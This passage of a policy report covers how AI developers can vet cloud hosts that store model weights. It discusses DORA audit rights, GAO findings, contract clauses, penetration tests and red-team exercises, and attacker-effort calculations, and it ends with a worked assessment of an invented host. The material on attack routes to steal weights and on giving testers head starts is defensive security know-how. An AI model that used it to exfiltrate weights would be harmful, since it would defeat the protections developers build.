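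An AI developer that isn't a financial firm can't invoke DORA against its host, but it can copy the audit clauses DORA requires. A host that serves European banks has already agreed to inspections and has staff who handle them. The developer can ask for the contract addendum the host offers financial customers and use it as a first draft.

### Sharing one audit among many customers

DORA's detailed rules also allow pooled audits, in which several firms inspect a provider together. The best-known group is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, initiated in 2017. Its members are European banks, insurers and other financial firms, which have audited Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The findings go to the members, so outsiders can learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

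Poo ​led audits reduce the number of separate audits a host must accommodate, and they make a thorough audit affordable. If 40 firms split the cost of a €1 million audit equally, each pays €25,000. However, the firms must agree on a common scope. A group of banks will mostly examine services that many of them use, and may have no interest in bare-metal AI servers.

Leading AI developers could set up a similar group, since several of them rent from the same neoclouds. Because they are rivals, they would probably want an independent auditor who reports to each of them on the host without revealing anything about the others' systems.

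### Direct oversight of the clouds

DORA also lets European financial authorities supervise the most important providers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They chose the companies using registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts (PwC Legal, 2026). A lead overseer for each designated provider can demand information, investigate, inspect sites and issue recommendations.

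A provider that obstructs the overseer risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €365 billion, the maximum is €10 million a day, or about €1.8 billion over six months. But the penalty doesn't apply to a provider that cooperates with an inspection and then declines to follow a recommendation. In that case, national regulators can, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend or stop using the service. That would be very disruptive if the service were one of the three largest clouds.

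Soon after the designations, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the regulators would have over American cloud companies. The list includes some of these companies' EU subsidiaries, but a cloud's management plane may be run from anywhere.

So far the public results are mostly administrative. PwC Legal describes joint examination teams set up by the end of 2025, draft plans for 2026 and preparations to charge the providers fees. The authorities have also published a first report on major technology incidents at financial firms. The legal publisher Chambers attributes about 29% of the 2025 incidents to failures at outside providers. Only 10% concerned cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. These figures fit DORA's main purpose of keeping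 banks running. They don't show whether inspections have made it harder to steal data from any cloud, and a secret theft might never be counted.

DORA may eventually apply to AI developers too. Business Quarter reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI companies would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable. A designated developer would itself have to allow inspections, and might then push harder for access to its hosts.

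### Customers that don't use their rights

Even a strong contract doesn't protect a customer who never enforces it. *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examines how four agencies supervised their cloud providers. GAO chose two systems at each agency and looked for evidence of three practices.

| Practice | Fully in place | Partly | Not in place |
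|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 3 systems | 5 | 0 |
| Procedures for incident response and recovery | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Service agreement with measurable targets and means of enforcement | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The Department of Transportation passed every check. The Department of Veterans Affairs requires its staff to collect audit logs from all its cloud systems, but gave GAO no evidence that they had collected or reviewed any for the two systems. When GAO asked for one system's service agreement, officials pointed to websites with general terms. The State Department couldn't show that it had reviewed one provider's monitoring reports, and said that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganisation.

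GAO warns that eight systems can't represent the whole government. It also judged agencies on the evidence they provided, so an agency may have done more than it could prove. But GAO had found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023. Even when backed by federal rules, these agencies didn't always read what their providers sent. A developer that negotiates a feed of access logs should decide at the same time who will read it, and who will take over when that person leaves.

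### How regulators get companies to comply

Companies in several other industries have had to protect things whose loss would mostly hurt other people. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven US schemes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records.

Self-assessment isn't enough, as two US examples show. Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations to judge their own protection of patients' records. When the regulators began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, including a lack of basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication.

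The nuclear regulator has the most leverage, because a plant can't operate without its licence. It requires operators to report security events and concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious incidents. For chemical sites, the government set 18 security goals and reviewed each high-risk site's own plan for meeting them, but its legal authority to enforce that scheme expired in 2023. The health regulator oversees more than a million organisations, and at one point had only 60 investigators.

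Regulators seldom use their harshest penalties. They usually require a repair plan with deadlines and punish only serious, repeated or wilful failures. Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which scheme produces the best security, because too little data on the companies' security is public.

A developer can build the same gradual pressure into a contract. If the developer's only remedy is to leave, the host knows the developer won't do so over a late repair, especially in the middle of a training run. A right to withhold part of the monthly fee gives the developer a smaller but more believable threat.

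### The US defence framework

The US government has started work on security rules that would cover hosts of model weights, but only for AI that the Defense Department acquires. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to write a security framework and impose it on contractors. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), expressly covers model weights and companies that store or host them. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department also has to weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI development.

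The law sets no deadline for the framework. The department owed Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that this date has passed and treats the framework's contents as the open question.

A further difficulty is that the Pentagon has since put on hold part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), one of the existing schemes Congress wants the framework to extend. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that in July it suspended the phase that would have required outside assessors to confirm contractors' compliance. For now it relies on self-assessments and some government-led checks. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the review, saying that "compliance doesn't equal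 security" and that she wants continuous checks. She has a point about yearly assessments, but the 2019 audits give reason to worry about the interim arrangement.

A Senate bill described in Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, would go further on disclosure. Companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the department who has access to their model weights, confirm the information at least every 90 days, and report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The bill hasn't become law, but a private developer could already ask its host for the same three commitments.

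### What is public about developers' own contracts

Very little is public about the audit rights that leading AI developers have obtained. Companies often announce the size of a hosting deal but rarely mention its security terms. A host listed on a US stock exchange may have to file a major contract with the securities regulator, but it can black out details that it treats as confidential and that investors don't need.

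The indirect evidence is mixed. Nanos and colleagues found that leading developers generally let a neocloud's operators view their systems but not change them, which suggests that these developers can dictate some terms. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's staff can't enter the accounts where AWS runs Claude. Neither arrangement shows whether a developer may inspect a server hall, receive logs of the host staff's activity or choose its own auditor, or whether any developer has ever used such a right. Anyone judging another company's vetting should ask to see the audit clause and the report of the latest audit under it.

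### Bargaining power

A developer's leverage depends mostly on how much the host would lose if the developer went elsewhere. A neocloud that expects a third of its revenue from one customer will probably accept inspections that a large cloud provider would refuse a start-up. A shortage of AI chips weakens the developer's position, since the host can then rent the same machines to a less demanding customer.

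A host's investment in a developer complicates these negotiations. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. An investor has its own reasons to protect the weights, but a developer may hesitate to withhold money from a company that helps fund it.

A developer that has already signed a contract can negotiate for audit rights again before renewing or expanding it. In return, it can offer concessions such as a longer commitment, payment for the host's time, or an auditor from a list both sides accept. A small developer that can't offer any of these can join a pooled audit or choose a host that already gives banks the audit rights the developer wants.

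### Clauses in plain words

A developer's lawyers would need to adapt these examples, and the figures are only a starting point:

> (1) The host will send the developer a record within an hour whenever its staff or contractors access the keys to the weights, or the machines or storage that hold them, giving the person's role, country and reason. (2) The developer's auditor may inspect any site that holds the weights twice a year with ten working days' notice, and once a year with 24 hours' notice. (3) The auditor may interview engineers without their managers, and may read the designs and source code of agreed components on the host's premises, but will not tell the developer anything about other tenants. (4) The host will report any suspected access to the weights or their keys within 24 hours, before it has confirmed the cause, and will keep all relevant logs for at least a year. (5) The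 host will block any serious fault within five days and remove its cause within 90. If it misses a deadline, the developer may withhold 10% of the monthly fee, and after 60 more days may leave without penalty. (6) When the contract ends, the host will keep the service running for up to six months while the developer moves. It will then delete every copy of the weights, including backups, and let the auditor check. (7) The host will obtain the same rights over its landlords and suppliers wherever they can reach the weights or the machines that hold them.

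Many neoclouds would find the last clause the hardest to agree to, because they rent space in other companies' data centres and can't promise access to a building they don't control. If the landlord refuses access, the developer should at least learn this before it sends the host its weights.

The third clause addresses other tenants' confidentiality by letting the auditor see more than the developer does. This also gives attackers a reason to bribe the auditor, who knows where the weights are and how the host guards them. The developer should therefore vet its auditors as carefully as it wants the host to vet technicians.

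### What even a full audit misses

An auditor with all these rights would still be limited to problems that somebody has recorded or that a skilled visitor can spot in a few weeks. Microsoft had complete access to its own systems but couldn't establish how Storm-0558 obtained the company's signing key, and an outside auditor would have had less access and less time.

Logs have a similar limit. Nobody logged the creation of the actor tokens that worked in every Entra ID tenant, so an auditor could have read every available record of staff access and found no sign of the tokens' misuse. An agent hired through the normal process might do only permitted work until the right moment, and would also leave clean records until then.

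Access to source code gives an auditor a better chance of finding new flaws, but a large cloud has far more code than one team can read. The auditor can confirm that the host monitors its machines for intruders but may still not know whether the monitoring would catch a skilled one. Hertogh and colleagues ran a memory-reading attack on Google's and Amazon's clouds, and neither company's monitoring detected it.

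## Testing a host by simulated attack

An auditor can confirm that a control exists and that staff follow it, while a simulated attack shows whether skilled people can get past it. Most hosts will say that someone tests them every year, but the test could be an overnight automated scan or a team spending three months trying to steal a file.

### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
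|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find known flaws | Find flaws in a defined system and prove that they work | Reach a target, such as the weights, by any permitted route |
| Typical length | Hours, repeated often | Days to weeks | Months |
| Do the defenders know? | Yes | Usually | Only a few managers do |
| Output | A list of outdated software and faulty settings | A list of flaws, with evidence and advice on repairs | An account of each route, how far the testers got and when the defenders noticed |

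A scanner compares a host's machines with a list of known problems, so it would not discover that one key opens every customer's database. A penetration tester might discover this, and can also combine several small faults into a serious attack. But penetration testers often examine one system in isolation, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to red-team exercises for financial firms. Testers who do this don't learn whether an attacker could trick an employee, use that person's login to reach the system, and steal the data unnoticed.

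### What the large clouds let customers attack

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers test their own machines without asking first. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* allows this only for listed services, so a developer should check that the services that will hold its model weights are listed. For example, Connect Customer, Amazon's contact-centre service, isn't on the list, and AWS refers customers with security requirements to their account team.

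None of the three companies gives customers a general right to attack the underlying systems that host their accounts. A post on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, quotes the company's ban on assessing AWS services or any infrastructure outside the customer's account. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* tells customers to make sure their tests affect only their own projects.

Microsoft allows a little more. Its *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* encourages customers to try to break out of some shared containers, and to use their own test accounts to show that one tenant can reach another. Testers who succeed must stop and report it. They may not search the internal network, collect secrets or move to other machines, according to Microsoft's summary of the rules. In most published cross-tenant attacks, the serious damage came after the escape, when the researchers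 found a credential that worked for other customers. Under Microsoft's rules, a customer's testers would have to stop before looking for one.

These limits protect other tenants, because a careless test could expose their data or crash their service. But they also stop customers from testing most of what the host is responsible for securing, including the management plane, the software that separates tenants, the key service and the staff (Microsoft forbids phishing its employees). A developer that says it has "penetration tested" its cloud environment has usually tested only its own configuration.

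### What a large customer can negotiate

A developer with enough bargaining power can ask for more in the contract, ideally a separate test region that the host builds like the real one but fills with dummy data. Testers can then attack the management plane without endangering anyone else. Because the copy may differ from the original, the developer should ask the host to list the differences and to use the same staff and monitoring tools in both regions.

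In a joint test, the host's attack team works with testers chosen by the developer. The host's team knows the systems and can stop the test if it threatens another tenant. The developer's testers can propose attacks that the host would rather not try, and can observe the results firsthand.

The host may instead offer results from tests it has already done. Microsoft, for example, points customers to its own red-team exercises against the infrastructure it manages. A summary with "no critical findings" is little use unless it also gives the scope, the number of testers, the time they had and the access they started with. The developer should also ask what the testers did not reach, and why.

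The permission has to cover the goal of the test. Microsoft's list of banned activities includes extracting model weights. The ban is probably meant to protect Microsoft's own models, but testers hired to copy a developer's weights would want a written exemption. Their target could be a file of random numbers, as large as the model and stored in the same way, instead of the real weights.

### The attacks that FedRAMP has required

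The most specific public rules for simulated attacks on a cloud host come from US government guidance. FedRAMP (2022) required testers to try six attack routes, except any that didn't apply to the service.

| Start | Target | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | The host's administrators | Send phishing emails, which the host lets through its filters |
| Internet | The cloud service | Attack exposed systems, with automatic blocking bypassed |
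| A customer's account | The management plane | Use the most powerful kind of customer account to look for a way in |
| A customer's account | Another customer | Try to get from one test tenant into a second |
| A mobile app | The service | Act as a user of the app |
| Software installed at the customer's end | The service | Attack through that software |

The two routes that start from a customer's account matter most for weights, because they cover what customers normally can't test themselves. FedRAMP wanted testers to attack the management plane in the live environment, since development and test environments "are rarely identical" to it. For the attack between customers, the host was supposed to give the testers two full production tenants. A host that followed this guidance should have a report on both attacks, and a developer should ask to see it.

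The guidance set no minimum team size or number of days. It required a new test at least once a year, though the customer agency could approve a different interval. Testers didn't have to repeat attacks on a lower layer that already had FedRAMP approval. If an inference company runs on a cloud with that approval, its test may leave out the cloud's systems, so the developer needs both companies' reports. FedRAMP also encouraged hosts to tell it about proposed tests "that seem too severe".

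The rules that replaced this approach in 2026 are looser. FedRAMP now treats penetration testing as one part of a continuing duty to find vulnerabilities, and the control lets the host decide how often to test and which systems to include. The consultancy Elevate, in *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, takes this to mean that the test no longer has to follow a fixed list of attacks. It recommends testing after every major change, which would be better than testing once a year. But a host could test often and never include an attack from one tenant on another. Reports from 2027 may follow either approach, so the buyer has to check that the report names that attack.

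Classes C and D also require independent penetration testers and red-team exercises, and an assessor must check both every year. The host still defines the exercises, so one host might have a team spend three months trying to take over its key service, while another runs a short exercise against its office network.

### Three months inside a European bank

The EU's rules for financial firms set stricter requirements for the attack itself. TIBER-EU is a common method for red-team exercises based on intelligence about real attackers. DORA made such tests compulsory for many important financial firms, and its detailed rules copy TIBER-EU's method and structure, according to the regulation that contains them (European Union, 2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) covers the use of these tests at the largest banks.

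After a preparation phase, an outside intelligence firm spends about four to six weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable systems, useful social media posts by staff and ways into the buildings. It also identifies who might attack the bank and how. The bank uses these findings to choose at least three attack scenarios, and the testers spend two or three weeks turning them into a plan.

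The attack then lasts at least 12 weeks on the live systems behind the bank's most important functions. Testers may use phishing, exploit software flaws and, with the bank's consent, enter a building to plant a device. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test. The team meets the testers and the supervising authority every week, and can suspend the attack if something goes wrong.

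Afterwards the testers and the defenders write separate reports and go through the attack together. They discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and resources, which a developer worried about state attackers would want to know. This closing phase takes about 18 weeks or more, so the whole exercise lasts most of a year. The ECB says tests should normally be three years apart.

For a developer, this is a better template than an ordinary penetration test, but it needs some changes. The three scenarios have to cover service disruption, data corruption and data theft. Testers who divided 12 weeks equally among the three would spend only four weeks on theft. A test for a host of model weights could spend all 12 on it.

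A host may point out that it has taken part in TIBER-EU tests. These tests have no pass mark, so taking part doesn't show that the host kept the testers out. When a shared test includes a supplier, at least one scenario should cover the supplier's systems, but only those that support the functions the banks chose to test. Under DORA, a cloud company that fears that a test could harm its other customers can agree to hire the testers itself for one pooled test on behalf of several financial firms. AI developers that share a host could copy this arrangement.

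Outsiders learn little about the results. The detailed reports describe working attacks, so the tested firm has to restrict who sees them. But an authority can ask for versions without sensitive details such as machine names, and a developer could ask its host for the same.

### What a result proves

If testers copy the dummy weights, they disprove the host's claim that nobody with their resources and starting access could do so, whatever paperwork the host has. The host can repair the fault and make the claim again, but the next testers should try variations of the attack, because the repair may block only the exact attack that worked.

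A failed simulated attack is evidence that a host can resist a real attacker only to the extent that the testers' effort resembled that attacker's. Four testers working for six weeks put in 24 person-weeks. RAND's top grade of attacker has 1,000 people, who would put in about 52,000 person-weeks in a year, over 2,000 times as much.

The last column below gives each group's chance of finding a flaw that takes 1,000 person-weeks of searching on average. It assumes that each week of work is equally likely to succeed:

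> chance = 1 − e^(−person-weeks ÷ 1,000)

| Group | People and time | Person-weeks | Compared with the test | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | 4 for 6 weeks | 24 | 1 | 2% |
| Long red-team exercise | 5 for 12 weeks | 60 | 2.5 times | 6% |
| OC3 operation | 10 for 3 months | 130 | 5 times | 12% |
| OC4 operation | 100 for a year | 5,200 | 217 times | 99% |
| OC5 operation | 1,000 for a year | 52,000 | 2,167 times | Almost 100% |

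A host with this flaw would pass the penetration test 98 times out of 100, but an OC4 operation would almost certainly breach it. A clean result is still some evidence against easier flaws. The same four testers would have a 91% chance of finding a flaw that takes only ten person-weeks of work, so if they find nothing, the systems they examined are unlikely to contain one that easy to find.

The figures are rough. People in a large team duplicate one another's work, so 1,000 attackers don't achieve 250 times as much as four. But a state service already has tools and exploits that would take the testers months to develop. The testers must also obey the law, so they can't bribe a technician or threaten an engineer's family, however much time they have.

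How quickly the defenders noticed the testers matters as much as how far the testers got. A real thief can copy the weights out within hours over a fast connection, so a host that discovered the testers the next morning would have discovered a real theft too late to stop it.

### Giving the testers a head start

A host can't pay for 5,200 person-weeks of testing, but it can give the testers what an attacker would have gained from most of that work. Suppose it takes 1,000 person-weeks to break out of a virtual machine and ten more to get from there to the decryption keys. Testers who start as an ordinary tenant will probably spend the whole test trying to break out and report that they failed. If they start outside the virtual machine, they have a 91% chance of finding the route to the keys in 24 person-weeks. If they find it, the developer learns that the virtual machine is the only barrier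 protecting its weights.

The choice of head start should follow the attack routes that worry the developer.

| What the host gives the testers | What it stands for | What they can then test |
|---|---|---|
| Control of one physical machine | An unknown flaw in the software that separates tenants | Whether one escape leads to other tenants or the management plane |
| An engineer's login and laptop | A stolen account, or a bribed or planted employee | Whether one person can read the weights or change who may use the key |
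| A technician's badge and an hour alone with a server | A corrupt technician | Locks, cameras, disk encryption and tampering alarms |
| Diagrams and source code | Months of spying | Faults that an outsider would need a long time to find |

TIBER-EU has a formal version of this, called a "leg-up". If the testers don't reach a stage by its deadline, the control team can give them access or information so that they can move on to the next one. The testers must record each leg-up. The control team shouldn't hand them the target itself or switch off security controls, since that would remove what they are there to test.

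Giving testers a head start, such as an engineer's login, deliberately assumes that the host's best defence has failed. Hosts may object to this, but RAND thinks an OC4 operation probably has a supply of unknown software flaws, so relying on any one piece of software would be rash. The test report has to state accurately what the test showed. If testers copied the file using an engineer's login, they showed that one dishonest engineer could do it, not that an outsider could.

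A developer might put the following brief in its contract:

The developer chooses five testers, and the host approves them. They have 12 weeks to copy a two-terabyte file of random numbers from the storage used for the weights to a computer outside the host's network. They start with one storage engineer's login. If after four weeks they have not got beyond the systems that engineer normally uses, the host gives them control of one physical machine. Only three managers at the host know about the test. The testers stop at once if they reach another customer's data. Their report lists every head start they were given, every route they tried and when the defenders noticed each step.

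This is still only 60 person-weeks, but the testers would spend them on the barriers closest to the weights, where a host usually has the least evidence that its controls work.

### Tests that never stop

A yearly test also becomes outdated. If someone mistakenly opens a route out of a protected network at a random point in the year, it will stay open for six months on average before the next test. An automated hourly test would find it after about 30 minutes.

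RAND describes automated tests of this kind for isolated networks, which are supposed to have no connection to the outside. In a simple version, a program inside the network would keep trying to send a harmless file to an outside computer, using every method its developers know. If the file ever arrives, the network isn't isolated. Similar programs could use one test tenant's account to try to read another's storage, or use a technician's login to request a decryption key.

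Such a program only repeats known attacks, so it supplements human testers rather than replacing them. It can also fail silently, so the host should sometimes deliberately open an attack route, under supervision, to confirm that the program detects it and that somebody responds to the alert. The test accounts should have access only to dummy data, because a spy who took them over could pass off suspicious activity as testing.

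### Cheaper flaws for both sides

AI systems that find software flaws have made testing cheaper. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing (2026) published significantly more flaws once they had one, and AI helped small teams break out of Vercel's virtual machines and get into OpenAI's systems.

AI helps attackers too. Suppose, as an illustration, that it lets everyone search ten times as much per week. The four testers' chance of finding the 1,000-week flaw would rise from 2% to 21%, but an OC3 group's chance would rise from 12% to 73%. A flaw that was mainly a problem against states would then be within reach of a criminal gang. An OC4 operation would almost certainly have found it without the increase. A host that tests for no more weeks than before is therefore worse off, even though the ratio between the testers' effort and the attackers' hasn't changed.

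The host has one advantage over outsiders, who normally have to work without its source code. It can give that code to the model and search each new version for flaws before release. To benefit, it has to fix what it finds and install other companies' fixes quickly. Attackers can use AI to study a published fix and work out how to exploit machines that don't have it, so hosts as slow as those that left NVIDIA's toolkit unpatched are in more danger than before.

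AI is much less useful for testing a host's buildings and staff. It can search code around the clock, but it can't walk into a server hall with a technician's badge to see whether a guard would stop it. A host that replaces human testers with an AI system may therefore leave its buildings and staff untested, even if it tests its software more thoroughly than before.

A buyer should therefore ask which AI model the testers used and when they ran the test. If models have improved greatly since then, a clean result is weak evidence that the host can resist attackers who use the newer ones. Leading developers can help by giving a host's testers access to their newest model before releasing it publicly.

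## A worked assessment of one host

Larkfield Cloud is an invented company that rents out AI servers, and every figure about it, including the probabilities and costs, is illustrative. It has a FedRAMP High authorization, a clean SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Its standard contract entitles customers to a copy of each year's SOC 2 report and to notice within 72 hours of a confirmed breach, but not to inspections. A developer wants to run its newest model there, along with an older one that several competitors have matched.

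The developer reads the documents first and finds two gaps in their scope. The FedRAMP certification covers Larkfield's storage, key service and ordinary virtual machines, but not the bare-metal AI servers Larkfield added eight months ago. The SOC 2 report leaves out the landlord of one of Larkfield's two data centres.

Larkfield also had a cross-tenant flaw. In 2024, a researcher found that a monitoring service's key opened every customer's logs. Larkfield blocked the attack within three days and replaced the key five months later. The flaw had existed for 20 months but the access logs went back only 12, so Larkfield can't rule out that someone used it during the first eight.

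### Two requirements

For organised criminals, the developer writes:

> Any single OC3 operation will have at most a 5% chance of copying enough of the weights to run the model, from delivery until Larkfield has shown that it has deleted every copy. The attackers may start with an ordinary tenant's account or one Larkfield employee's login.

For a top state service, it writes:

> Any single OC4 operation will have at most a 5% chance of doing the same in that period. The attackers may start with control of one physical machine, the help of one engineer or technician, or a component they tampered with before delivery. Larkfield's executives, contractors and landlords count as possible accomplices.

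The second requirement stops at OC4 because RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. An OC5 requirement would therefore rule out every host before the developer had looked at any evidence. If the developer believes a state would make its newest model a top-priority target, the developer should record that no host can meet the requirement it needs.

The last sentence of the state requirement avoids the kind of dispute Anthropic had in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that a developer's weights are no more secure than its hosts. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic then promised protection against corporate spies but excluded "sophisticated insiders". Habryka thought an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could have a team extract Claude's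 weights from machines in the company's own data centres. He also thought few readers would take "insiders" to include a host's staff.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied the same protections in the clouds as everywhere else. He later said that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the concern. Habryka estimated that this reading might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to weights. Both sides thought such a theft unlikely, and Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year. Much of the argument was about one undefined word, which a developer can define in its requirement.

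### Claim by claim

| Claim | Evidence Larkfield offers | Attacker it addresses | What is missing | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can't misuse their access | Background checks; 25 access approvals with no exceptions | OC2, and some OC3 insiders | How many people can reach the weights or keys, and from which countries | A list of roles; a live feed of access logs; a test that starts from an engineer's login |
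| Tenants can't reach one another | A yearly penetration test; the repair of the 2024 flaw | OC2 | Other keys that open several tenants' data; any test of the AI servers | Whole machines; a list of shared credentials; a test that starts outside the virtual machine |
| Nobody else can use the keys | A certified key service | OC3 thieves who copy stored files | Who can change the key policy | Keys outside Larkfield's systems; two-person approval of policy changes |
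| The hardware is genuine | A questionnaire for suppliers | Sellers of counterfeit parts | Any check for deliberate tampering | An inventory of critical parts; physical inspection; a check of each machine's start-up software |
| Outsiders can't touch the machines | Guards, badges and cameras | OC1 to OC2 intruders | The landlord's technicians; attacks on running memory | The landlord's own report; two-person entry; a test with a technician's badge |
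| Larkfield would notice a theft | A monitoring team on duty day and night | Noisy criminals, such as ransomware gangs | How long the team takes to notice a quiet intruder | A cap on outgoing traffic; an unannounced attempt to copy a dummy model |

The developer shouldn't average these rows. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights. For example, a technician working for Larkfield's landlord could steal the weights even if Larkfield's software were excellent.

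The evidence is weakest for hardware. A questionnaire records only what suppliers report about themselves, and a supplier infiltrated by a state might still answer in good faith. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that buyers rank components by how critical they are, inspect them for counterfeits and tampering, and extend the same requirements to their suppliers' own suppliers. Larkfield could start listing and ranking its components now, but as a small host it has little influence over chip makers.

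RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes FedRAMP High, but as one item among dozens. It also includes, carried over from SL3, a red-team exercise by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to designs and source code. Larkfield has FedRAMP High but lacks the red-team exercise, which is an important SL3 item.

### How far the evidence moves a belief

Before looking at Larkfield's evidence, the developer estimates a 10% chance that Larkfield could meet the state requirement. One reason to start low is that the reported reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic placed both at or just below SL3, though those reviews didn't cover hosts.

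The developer then assumes that 95% of the hosts that could withstand the state service hold FedRAMP High, and that 90% of those that couldn't hold it too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives:

> (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 10.5%

The certification has raised the probability by half a percentage point. Now suppose instead that Larkfield goes through a demanding red-team exercise, which 90% of the hosts that could withstand the state service would pass, against 30% of the others. If Larkfield passes, the original 10% becomes:

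> (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25%

If Larkfield fails, the 10% falls to about 1.6%. It stays above zero because the testers are given a head start, such as an engineer's login, that a real attacker might never get.

The same evidence can be much stronger when the attackers are criminals. The next table applies the assumptions above to 1,000 imaginary hosts and adds a guess about how many could stop an OC3 operation.

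| What the host could withstand | Hosts | Hold FedRAMP High | Would pass the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and the state service | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Criminals only | 700 | 690 | 260 |
| Neither | 200 | 120 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 905 | 360 |

Of all 1,000 hosts, 80% could withstand criminals. Of the 905 certified hosts, 785 (87%) could, so certification reduces the developer's doubt by about a third, from 20% to 13%. Only 16% of the 95 uncertified hosts could, because the assessment screens out many hosts with poor basic security. The exercise is better evidence on both counts, and 97% of the hosts that pass it could withstand criminals.

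The results depend most on how often a weak host produces the same evidence as a strong one. If 60% of the hosts that couldn't withstand a state passed the exercise, a pass would raise the probability that this host could from 10% to only 14%. If 10% of them passed, it would rise to 50%. The developer can lower the share of weak hosts that pass by choosing better testers and giving them more time and access, but it has no such influence over a certification whose rules somebody else wrote.

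How common the certification is also matters. When 90.5% of hosts hold it, learning that a host is certified can't multiply the probability of anything else about that host by more than 1 ÷ 0.905, or about 1.1. If the developer had started from a 50% chance that a host could withstand criminals, the certification would have raised that to only 55%, even if every host that could withstand them were certified.

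The starting probability is the hardest figure to defend. Some of RAND's experts thought its SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that started at 2% would reach about 6% if the host passed the exercise, and one that started at 30% would reach 56%. The certification would not change the figure by much more than one percentage point in either case.

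Combining certifications doesn't help much either. Larkfield's three aren't independent, because they rest on much of the same evidence. Even if they were independent and equally informative, together they would raise the 10% only to 11.6%. The gap in the logs after the 2024 flaw could easily outweigh them. If 40% of strong hosts and 60% of weak ones had such a gap, it would lower the 10% to about 7%.

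In principle, four passed exercises would raise the 10% to 90%, since each one triples the odds. But this also assumes the exercises are independent, and a flaw too hard for one team to find in 12 weeks will probably be too hard for the next three.

These calculations assume the certification covers the machines that will run the models. It doesn't cover Larkfield's AI servers, so even the half percentage point is too high.

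### Five possible decisions

Suppose the developer wants to be 90% sure that Larkfield can resist criminals before placing either model there, and 80% sure that it can resist the state service before placing the newest. If Larkfield passed the exercise, that would be enough for the older model. No result could justify placing the newest model with Larkfield as it stands, so the developer should get the system changed before spending the testing budget.

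| Decision | Extra cost and delay | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | None; two weeks | The model earns money at once, and its theft would do little harm | The developer relies on evidence that mostly concerns ordinary threats |
| Accept for less capable models only | $2 million for an exercise; four months | Protection matches what a thief would gain | The newest model needs another home |
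| Add its own safeguards | $6 million; five months | Most need little cooperation from Larkfield | They can't fix the building, the staff or the hardware supply |
| Require changes first | $15 million, perhaps shared; nine months or more | It deals with the gaps that only Larkfield can close | Larkfield may refuse, or finish late |
| Decline | The search for another host; three to twelve months | It removes the risk at Larkfield entirely | The next host may be no better |

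Accepting a host for some models only is a familiar idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic's older policy matched capability levels with security measures and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the measures in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic has since argued that some of those commitments make sense only under certain conditions. A developer that sets a capability limit for Larkfield will face similar pressure, because moving the newest model onto machines that already work is the quickest option. The developer should write down the limit and name someone outside the product team to approve any exception.

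The developer could add its own safeguards by renting whole machines, keeping the decryption keys outside the host and using confidential computing. These would have blocked several of the cross-tenant attacks on the large clouds. But they would do less against a technician who attacks a running chip, and the developer would have to defend the outside key service.

Some changes take much longer than nine months. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires years of preparing buildings and hardware beforehand. They point out that a customer can't retroactively gain influence over a chip maker's plans. The developer should therefore ask Larkfield to start the slowest changes first, even if it doesn't need them yet. Two-person entry to the server hall can follow within weeks.

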